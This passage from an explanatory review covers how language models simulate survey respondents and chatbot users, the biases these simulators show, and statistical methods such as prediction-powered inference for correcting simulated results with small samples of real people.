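Asking in the third person was the most dependable change, removing about a fifth of the gap for the small Llama model and GPT-4.1-mini. It made the larger Llama slightly worse on average, though that could be chance. Promising no judgment clearly made GPT-4.1-mini worse. Chapala and colleagues suggest that mentioning honesty and judgment may remind the model that someone is evaluating it, but they didn't test this.

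They also tried reversing the questions, which worked poorly. They reversed a question about men working while women stay home by asking about couples who share both kinds of work. That is arguably a different question, and all three models did much worse on it.

Correcting for kindness can also make a model's answers less accurate when they weren't too kind to begin with. With the original wording, the larger Llama supported gay marriage less often than people did, and the third-person version reduced its support further. The desirable answer was the more left-leaning one on all nine questions, so the models' preference for desirable answers may partly reflect a political lean.

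### Learning from the other side of the chat

Naous and colleagues tried training a model on what users write instead of what assistants write. They used 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT to train it to write the user's next message, given the conversation so far and a short summary of what the user wanted. The resulting model, UserLM-8b, also learned when to stop replying. It scored 64 out of 100 for ending conversations where real users had, compared with 1 for GPT-4o.

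UserLM was also harder to divert from its original question, keeping to it 95% of the time. An AI detector rated its messages 80% likely to be human-written on average, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's.

As the assistant in math and coding tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but no people attempted these tasks. UserLM also often invented extra demands, such as forbidding convenient programming functions, so part of the drop may come from harder tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded less often with UserLM than with human users.

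Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *HumanLM* that models trained to imitate users' replies matched the users' tone well but often took the opposite view. Their own model, HumanLM, is trained to infer a person's state of mind before writing a reply, whereas Socrates was trained to reproduce survey answers. HumanLM first describes the person's beliefs, goals, values, emotions, stance and way of communicating. During training, another model compares these descriptions with the person's real reply and rewards those that fit.

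Wu and colleagues tested HumanLM on six collections of real writing, including book reviews and comments on news videos. It averaged 13.2 out of 100 for matching the content of people's replies, and the best alternatives averaged 10.4. That is a clear gain, but the low scores show how hard it is to predict what a particular person will write.

In a live test, 111 people wrote a reply to a Reddit post and then compared it with three simulated replies. HumanLM's reply was the most similar 41% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Participants noted that HumanLM was more likely to share their stance and their main reasons for it. The researchers also found it better at matching the strength of people's emotions, such as mild indignation, where the other models could sound too neutral. These results are encouraging for making simulated people less bland, though the study didn't measure positivity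 bias separately.

### Profiles taken from real chats

Training a model takes data and computing power. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses prompts based on 7,275 real ChatGPT users. GPT-4o read each user's past messages and produced up to 15 instructions, each with examples from that user. One instruction was to use "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation. The examples are meant to show the simulator how strong a habit is, since the instruction alone can lead to caricature.

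The researchers had a model compare 600 simulated conversations with the originals on five qualities. The match rate was 24.2% without profiles and 45.3% with them. One quality, technical knowledge, matched 93% of the time with or without profiles. On the other four, which include tone and pacing, profiles raised the average match rate from about 7% to 33%.

Phan and colleagues have since reported a score of 94.0 on this test for their trained simulator, MIMESIS-9B, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5. Training seems able to solve most of the problem of sounding like a real user, but a simulator that sounds exactly like a hesitant customer could still buy far too often.

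### Making the other side earn it

The gate that Liu and colleagues studied controls what a simulated person is willing to reveal. It first appeared in *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of chatbots meant to provide emotional companionship. If the simulated user were too open, a chatbot could do well on such a test just by asking many questions.

Everything the simulated person might say has a depth: surface facts, feelings or deep vulnerabilities. The person starts at trust level 0, and the chatbot's behavior moves the level up or down. Levels 0 and 1 allow only surface facts, levels 2 and 3 also allow feelings, and level 4 allows everything. These are the main rules:

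| What the chatbot does | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Accurately names or reflects a feeling | Rises to level 2 |
| Keeps doing so for at least two exchanges | Rises from level 2 to 3 |
| Stays with a disclosed feeling without avoiding it or lecturing | Rises from level 3 to 4 |
| Gives a bland reply | Falls to level 1, if it was higher |
| Judges or lectures | Falls by one level, and the person becomes guarded about the subject |

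A chatbot therefore can't reach the deepest material with one sympathetic sentence, and the person can withhold it even at level 4. Some of the rules are questionable. At level 4, a bland reply lowers trust by three levels, while a lecture lowers it by only one. The person also becomes guarded after a lecture, which may partly make up for the smaller drop, but many people would forgive a dull reply more easily than a lecture.

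Liu and colleagues measured how much more often simulated people shared more than surface facts with a considerate chatbot than with one that upset them. In English, the difference was 14 percentage points for an untrained model and 68 after training. The trained simulator's behavior mostly reflects its designers' theory of trust, since training on real conversations alone didn't produce it. In a comparison in Chinese, the difference was 8 points for a simulator trained only on real chats and 61 for one trained only on artificial conversations that followed the designers' rules.

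That theory only partly fits real people. In 999 real conversations, deeper disclosures tended to come after the chatbot had passed a gate, as the rules predict. But the number of gates the chatbot passed didn't reliably predict how deep a person's disclosures eventually became. Some people may confide in a chatbot quickly because it isn't a person, and the rules don't account for this.

Five members of the project team also tried to tell the simulator's next message from the real person's. They mistook the simulator's for the real one 38% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

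The gate affected how the simulator ranked 12 chatbots. When the researchers left the gate information out of training, some chatbots moved by up to three places, though their scores hardly changed. The full version's ranking correlated at 0.993 with the published one, but the published ranking came from the same kind of gated simulator. The correlation therefore shows that the test is repeatable, but it is still unknown whether real users would rank the chatbots the same way.

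Prompting GPT-5.1 to play the same people barely changed the chatbots' ranking either, but it raised every chatbot's score, by 0.521 points on average. A developer choosing between chatbots might not notice the increase, but someone comparing this year's score with last year's could think a chatbot had improved when the new simulator just gives higher scores.

### One good salesperson and one bad one

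*ConvApparel*, a Google study (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), tested whether simulated people react to bad treatment. For comparison, 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. Without telling them, the researchers sent about 80% of the shopping tasks to a helpful assistant and the rest to one designed to misread requests, dwell on trivia and search badly. This produced 4,146 conversations. Participants then went through their own conversations turn by turn and reported how they had felt.

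People reported more frustration with the bad assistant than with the good one (a rate of 0.16 versus 0.06) and less satisfaction (0.23 versus 0.38).

A simulator can match people's average frustration without reacting to the service it receives. If 80% of the service is good and 20% is bad, people's overall frustration rate is about 8% (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 16). A simulated shopper that complained at random 8% of the time would match that average, but its complaints couldn't be used to tell the assistants apart.

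The researchers therefore trained simulators only on conversations with the good assistant, then had them talk to the bad one. A simulator should become frustrated if it had learned how people respond to service, but would stay as content as before if it had only copied its examples. They call this counterfactual validation because it tests predictions of what people would do in a situation missing from the training data.

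The researchers compared three simulators based on Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which included an instruction to quit if it felt too annoyed. The second also received the three most similar human conversations before each message. The third was Gemini 2.5 Flash fine-tuned on the human conversations.

Meshi and Goldman (2026) report in *ConvApparel*, a Google blog post about the study, that the prompted simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient with the bad assistant. The other two simulators showed noticeably more frustration and rejected more recommendations, although they had never seen the bad assistant. The model apparently learned more from even a few relevant examples of real behavior than from a direct instruction to leave.

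This is the most convincing evidence that real conversations can make simulated people less patient when they should be. However, a language model judged the emotions in the conversations, and Meshi and colleagues found that it tended to exaggerate the difference between the two assistants. A classifier also recognized nearly all the simulated conversations as artificial, partly from their flawless grammar. It is not yet known whether these simulators help developers build better shopping assistants.

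### Why harsher isn't always more accurate

Zhou and colleagues tried the much simpler approach of telling the model to be difficult when it played a customer, which fixed some behaviors and worsened others. Zhu and colleagues describe a more obvious failure, which they call directive amplification. When told that it was "extremely distraught," Llama 3-70b added stage directions such as "*sobbing*" to its messages, while GPT-4o just wrote that it was really upset.

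Simulated customers probably exaggerate their anger because a model trained to follow instructions treats the customer's mood as the task and displays it in every message. A real customer who is upset about a flight mostly writes about the flight. The exaggerated anger may therefore come from the same tendency to comply as the excessive politeness.

Emotional instructions affect some models more than others. In τ-bench, a customer-service test, GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with the instructions and 514 without them, and the share containing words of frustration rose from 2.1% to 16.7%. For GPT-4o, that share rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%.

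Zhu and colleagues also compared how often a GPT-4.1 agent succeeded on the retail tasks, averaged over six models playing the customer:

| Instructions to the simulated customer | Agent's success |
|---|---|
| The task only | 68.4% |
| The task and a real user's writing style | 64.9% |
| The task and the test's original emotional instructions | 61.4% |

The researchers argue that real writing styles make the test more realistic. But the effect varied widely between models, from a gain of 5.7 points to a loss of 15.5 points, so the average drop of 3.5 points could be due to chance. No people did the tasks in this study, so it can't show which of the three figures is closest to the truth.

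Some of the failures also seem unlike anything a real customer would cause. In one airline task, the simulated traveler was supposed to cancel two reservations. Imitating the terse style of a person who had been chatting about something else, it asked the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed," and the agent canceled four. People do write short messages, but someone with money at stake would probably say which reservations they meant.

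Telling a model to be harsh can correct its average response, as it did for Chen's simulated parents. But how harsh the instructions need to be depends on the model and the situation, and the strict prompt for peer reviewers showed that a lower average doesn't mean better judgment.

Difficult simulated users are still useful for finding an agent's weaknesses. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* describes simulated users who ask for unavailable services, go off topic, lose patience or send incomplete messages. Agents did significantly worse with them. A developer can fix these failures without knowing how often real users behave this way, but needs to know that to predict how often the agent will fail.

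## Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

Better prompts and training are meant to make simulated people more like real ones. A company can also leave the simulation unchanged, measure its error by comparing its answers with those of a few real people, and subtract that error from the result. Statisticians call this rectification, and its best-known form is prediction-powered inference.

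Take pitch A from the earlier example, which scored 4.2 in the simulation but 3.3 with real people. Suppose the company doesn't know the real figure yet and will only launch the pitch at 3.5 or above. It can correct the simulation in four steps:

1. Simulate ratings from 10,000 people who match the target market. They average 4.2.
2. Collect real ratings from 100 people picked at random from the same market.
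3. Simulate those same 100 people with the same model and prompt, and subtract each simulated rating from the real one. The differences average −0.9, with a standard deviation of 1.0.
4. Add the average difference to the simulated average: 4.2 − 0.9 = 3.3.

As a formula, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)$$

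Here $f(x)$ is the simulated rating for a person with description $x$. The first sum covers the $N$ = 10,000 simulated people, and the second covers the $n$ = 100 real people, whose own ratings are $y_i$.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the variance of this estimate as $\sigma_f^2/N + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/n$, where $\sigma_f$ is the spread of the simulated ratings and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is the spread of the differences. With 10,000 simulated ratings, the first term is negligible, so the standard error is about 1.0/√100 = 0.1 and the 95% interval is 3.3 plus or minus about 0.2. The company should probably drop pitch A, although the top of the interval almost reaches 3.5.

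The model's bias cancels because it enters the simulated average and the average difference with opposite signs. If every simulated rating were half a point higher, the simulated average would be 4.7 and the average difference −1.4, which still gives 3.3. Even if the model rated everything 5, the estimate would be no worse than one from the human sample alone, because it would equal the average of the 100 real ratings.

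### Which 100 people?

According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the method needs real answers from a representative part of the target population but assumes nothing about the quality of the predictions. The company can therefore use it even with a model that predicts poorly.

Suppose half the market is under 40, and the model's ratings are 0.5 too high for this group and 1.3 too high for everyone else. The right correction is the average, 0.9. If the company recruits its 100 people on a university campus, it will measure an error of 0.5, estimate the rating at 3.7 and launch the pitch. Recruiting another thousand students would make the company more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

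If the company knows how its sample differs from the market, for example in age, it can weight the answers as pollsters do. But weighting can't correct for a difference nobody has measured. For example, people who answer surveys may be easier to please than people who don't.

The model also must not have learned from the 100 people's answers, or it will look more accurate on them than it is on everyone else. The interval assumes that the answers are independent, which they aren't if several come from one household. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to such grouped data. The correction only moves the estimate toward what people report, so if shoppers overstate their interest in a product, the corrected estimate will be too high.

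### How many people is a simulation worth?

Subtracting the full error removes the bias, but it can also make the estimate less precise than the 100 real ratings alone. Let $r$ be the correlation, across people, between real and simulated answers to the same question. If both kinds of answer have variance $\sigma^2$, the differences between them have variance $2\sigma^2(1-r)$, which is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only if $r$ is above 0.5. At 0.20, the average for the Columbia digital twins, the differences have 1.6 times the variance of the real answers. The corrected estimate would then be only about as precise as the average of 63 real ratings, so the company would do better to ignore the simulation.

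In *PPI++* (2023), Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic solve this by giving the simulation a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n)$$

The estimate starts from $\bar{y}$, the average of the real ratings. The bracket compares the simulated average for the whole market with the simulated average for the 100 people. If these are 4.2 and 4.3, the company has probably recruited slightly too many enthusiasts, so the formula lowers the estimate. A weight of 1 is the same as subtracting the full error, and a weight of 0 leaves the model out.

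With unlimited simulated answers, the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_y^2 - 2\lambda r\,\sigma_y\sigma_f + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_y$ is the spread of the real answers. This is smallest when $\lambda = r\sigma_y/\sigma_f$, which gives $\sigma_y^2(1-r^2)/n$. A plain average of $m$ people has a variance of $\sigma_y^2/m$. Setting the two equal shows that $n$ real answers plus the simulation are worth

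$$m = \frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

| Correlation across people | What 100 real answers are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 |
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

Chen, Guo and Li show that no other unbiased method can produce a more precise estimate from the same predictions, provided that real answers increase linearly with simulated ones. Simulating more people hardly helps either. At a correlation of 0.7, 10,000 simulated answers already make the estimate from the 100 people as precise as one from 194 people without simulation.

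Only the correlation across people counts, so GPT-4's 0.85 across different messages is no use here.

At low correlations, the simulation may cost more than it saves. If a human answer costs $5 and a simulated one costs a cent, 10,000 simulated answers cost $100. With $r$ = 0.2, they replace four human answers, which would have cost $20.

The table also assumes that the company knows the best weight, but in practice the company has to estimate that weight from the same 100 people. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that estimating the weight can add more error than the simulation removes. If the answers follow a bell curve, the simulation helps only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. This threshold is 0.10 for 100 people but 0.24 for 20, so using a simulation with a correlation of 0.2 would make an estimate from 20 people less accurate.

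Estimating the weight and the average from the same people also makes the interval too narrow. The usual remedy is to split the people in half, estimate the weight from one half and the average from the other, then swap the halves and average the two results.

Gains on real data have been modest. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, proposed treating simulated answers as "potentially informative observations" alongside human ones. They combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, and Hullman and colleagues report that this raised the effective sample size from 10,000 to at most 11,275. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether researchers with enough human answers to measure the bias reliably would be just as happy using those answers alone, and at the correlations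 seen so far, many probably would.

*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) tested the method on two large surveys. Optimal weighting reduced the squared error by only 3.6% in one and 1.5% in the other. The best weight for the simulation was zero on 26 of 68 questions in the first survey and 40 of 133 in the second, so the simulation did not help on those questions.

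They gained more by varying how many people answered each question. They made that number proportional to the square root of the variance left after correction, so a question with four times the remaining variance gets twice as many people. Together with the weighting, this reduced the squared error by 11.4% and 10.5%, compared with asking equal numbers of people each question and using no simulation. But because the simulation removed so little variance, the rule must mostly be assigning more people to questions on which people's answers vary widely, and a pollster could estimate that variation from old surveys without a simulation.

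### Why simulated answers can't count as people

Adding the simulated answers to the sample without correcting them can produce a wrong average with a misleadingly small margin of error. If the company pooled its 100 real ratings, averaging 3.3, with the 10,000 simulated ones, the average would be 4.19. Standard software would report a margin of error of about 0.02, because it would count all 10,100 ratings as answers from people. The true average would differ from 4.19 by more than 40 times that margin, which covers only random sampling error and not the errors that the simulated answers share.

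High accuracy doesn't make pooling or substitution safe. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which predicted labels were right 90% of the time. When Egami's team used the labels in a regression as if they were real, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. The errors were related to the variables in the regression, so they didn't average out.

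### Training the model or correcting it

Real answers can also be used to fine-tune the model, but the same answers can't then be used to correct its results. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues studied how to divide real answers between the two uses in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2026). They simulated answers to three survey questions: what people had eaten in the past 24 hours, how their standard of living compared with their parents', and how well Supreme Court justices keep their politics out of major cases. They used four models, including GPT-4o mini, and corrected the results with 100 real answers per question.

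| How they simulated people | Average error, uncorrected | Average error, corrected with optimal weighting | Gain in precision over the 100 people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on earlier answers to the same survey | 35% | 2.8% | 1–3% |
| Fine-tuning on other opinion surveys | 86% | 3.5% | 1–2% |
| Demographics in the prompt | 56% | 4.3% | 3–6% |
| Personas based on each person's earlier answers | 51% | 5.4% | 1–14% |

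The error falls sharply, but mostly because of the real people's answers. The average weight on the simulation was only 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. When Krsteski and colleagues subtracted the full error instead, the 100 people were only as useful as 57 to 68 people would be without the simulation.

The choice of simulation hardly affected the corrected error. For calories eaten, the uncorrected error ranged from 3% to 360%, depending on the model and method. After correction, every combination had an average error between 3.3% and 4.1% over 100 random samples of people.

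The researchers then divided 1,000 real answers about diet between fine-tuning and correction, trying different splits. The error was lowest when 20% went to fine-tuning. It averaged 1.2% when at most 200 answers went to fine-tuning, 1.9% with 400 and 3.0% with 600 or more. They conclude that most of the answers should go to correction.

Their figures suggest that skipping fine-tuning may be better if the goal is a single average. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so an error of about 3.7% with 100 people implies about 1.2% with 1,000, which is as good as the best split between fine-tuning and correction. Fine-tuning raised the gain in precision from 0.3% to 1.2%, but this gain seems to be relative to the people left for correction. A gain of 1.2% makes 400 people as informative as 405, which doesn't make up for using the other 600 for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning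 makes more sense for someone who also wants to ask the simulated people follow-up questions, since correction changes the average but not the individual answers.

Fine-tuning helps when the model has more relevant information to work from. A written review, for example, predicts its rating far better than someone's age and income predict what they eat for lunch. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (Ye, Zhao and Wang, 2025) estimated average ratings from a collection of wine reviews with 48 to 54% fewer human ratings than a plain average would need.

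They also fine-tuned the model to make consistent errors instead of small ones, which reduced the variance of the final estimate by 22 to 42%. Fine-tuning normally penalizes every error, but a model that is exactly 0.9 too high for everyone works perfectly here, because the correction removes the 0.9.

A correction that improves the estimate for the whole population can make it worse for a subgroup. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one correction to everybody in the diet survey, the error fell for six of the seven groups they examined but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. In the campus example, the simulation's error differs by age, so subtracting the correct overall adjustment of 0.9 from everyone makes the estimate 0.4 too low for people under 40 and 0.4 too high for the rest. Accurate figures for each group require enough real people in each to correct the groups separately.

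### Correcting an experiment

The same idea works for treatment effects. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026), van Loon and Kanopka study experiments in which real people are only some of the participants, while a model predicts answers for all of them. For each condition $d$ (message or no message), the corrected average is

$$\hat{\mu}_d = \bar{Y}_d + \lambda_d\,(\bar{S}^{(d)}_U - \bar{S}^{(d)}_O)$$

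$\bar{Y}_d$ is the average of the real answers, and the two $\bar{S}$ terms are the average predictions for people without and with real answers. The estimated effect is the difference between the two corrected averages. Because each condition gets its own correction, this method also corrects predictions that are too high for only one message, which simply subtracting the simulated averages doesn't do.

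The researchers' software guide, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), works through an invented experiment with 200 real participants, 1,000 simulated ones and a true effect of 0.30:

| Method | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Real people only | 0.50 | 0.133 |
| One prediction per person | 0.36 | 0.103 |
| Two predictions per person, with and without the message | 0.17 | 0.097 |

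In theory, asking for two predictions helps because a persona who likes everything will score high in both, and subtracting one from the other cancels this out. The guide recommends this method for the example, but the resulting estimate is probably biased low. The code generates both predictions from the answer each person gave after being assigned to a condition, so the predictions already contain part of the message's effect. Over many runs, the two-prediction estimate would average about 0.15, half the true effect.

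*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) recommends giving the model only information from before the experiment, which would avoid this problem with a real model. The mistake is still easy to make, for example by including a participant's later comments in the persona.

The guide also plans a $5,000 study in which a person costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. It recommends 970 real people and 7,500 simulated ones, which gives a standard error of 0.043, compared with 0.060 for 1,000 real people alone. Using one prediction per person gives 0.044, so the simpler method is nearly as precise. But the example's invented predictions correlate with the answers at about 0.77 and 0.64. With a correlation of 0.2, spending the same money would improve precision by no more than adding 4% more people would.

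An earlier measurement of the same outcome may be a cheaper source of predictions than a language model. In an application at a technology platform, *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction* found that a language model's predictions added little once the researchers had each user's earlier value. In a message experiment, researchers could get this value by asking people for their opinion before they read the message as well as after.

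### Trying prompts until one fits

Someone who has 100 real answers may be tempted to adjust the prompt until the simulation matches them. Changing the prompt can change the error a lot. In Krsteski and colleagues' diet survey, four versions of the prompt gave errors of 10%, 20%, 25% and 35%. The version with the largest error asked the model several times whether it had forgotten anything, and the model kept adding food.

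Suppose a company tries 20 prompts that all make ratings 0.2 too high. With 100 people, each measured error will typically be off by about 0.1 through chance. If chance affects each prompt independently, the lowest of the 20 measured errors will be about 0.01 on average. The company would conclude that this prompt was unbiased, though its ratings would still be 0.2 too high. In practice, the effect would be smaller, because testing every prompt against the same 100 people means the chance errors are partly shared. But a company could easily try more than 20 variations, since three models, three levels of randomness, three lengths of persona and three answer formats make 81 combinations.

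The company can avoid this by choosing the model, prompt and number of runs before it collects any real answers. If it wants to compare prompts, it should compare them on one group of people and measure the best one's error on another. Hullman and colleagues describe how Manning and Horton (2025) did this with scenarios instead of people. They defined a complete set of possible scenarios, drew a random sample, and used one part of the sample to choose the best combination of prompts and the other part to test it. The test gives a fair estimate of accuracy across the whole set even if the model has memorized some of the scenarios.

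Rectification also requires held-out people. If the company selects a prompt using the same 100 people it uses for the correction, the prompt will seem to predict them better than it predicts anyone else, and the interval will be too narrow. The company should choose the prompt whose predictions correlate most strongly with answers across people, even if another prompt has a smaller average error, because the correction removes that error. It should preferably make this choice using answers from an earlier study, so that it can save all 100 new ones for the correction.

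### When a correction goes out of date

A measured error applies to one question, one population and one version of the simulation. In the original example, pitch B needed a correction of only 0.7, so reusing pitch A's 0.9 would give 3.5 instead of 3.7 and make a clear success look borderline. Those two pitches were for the same product, and a correction measured for toothpaste could be much further off when applied to insurance. A new country or age group can change the error just as much, as the campus example shows.

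When the model changes, the company may be able to reuse the answers it collected from the 100 people. It can run the new version on those people and on the 10,000 simulated ones, then measure the differences between the simulated and real answers again. This works as long as the people's opinions haven't changed and their answers aren't in the new model's training data. If the news has changed people's minds, the company needs to collect new answers.

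A model's usefulness for a type of question seems to last longer than the correction does. Ye and Yoganarasimhan found that the variance left after correction was highly stable from one survey wave to the next. They could also partly predict this variance for new questions from the wording, with rank correlations of 0.73 and 0.48 in their two surveys. Reusing an old correction is riskier than relying on these predictions, because it can bias the answer, while a bad prediction only assigns some respondents to the wrong questions.

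A small check can detect only large changes. If the differences between real and simulated ratings still have a standard deviation of 1.0, ratings from 25 new people will give the average error to within about 0.4. That is enough to detect a correction that has gone badly wrong, but not the 0.2 difference between pitches A and B. Detecting a difference that small even half the time would take about 100 people.
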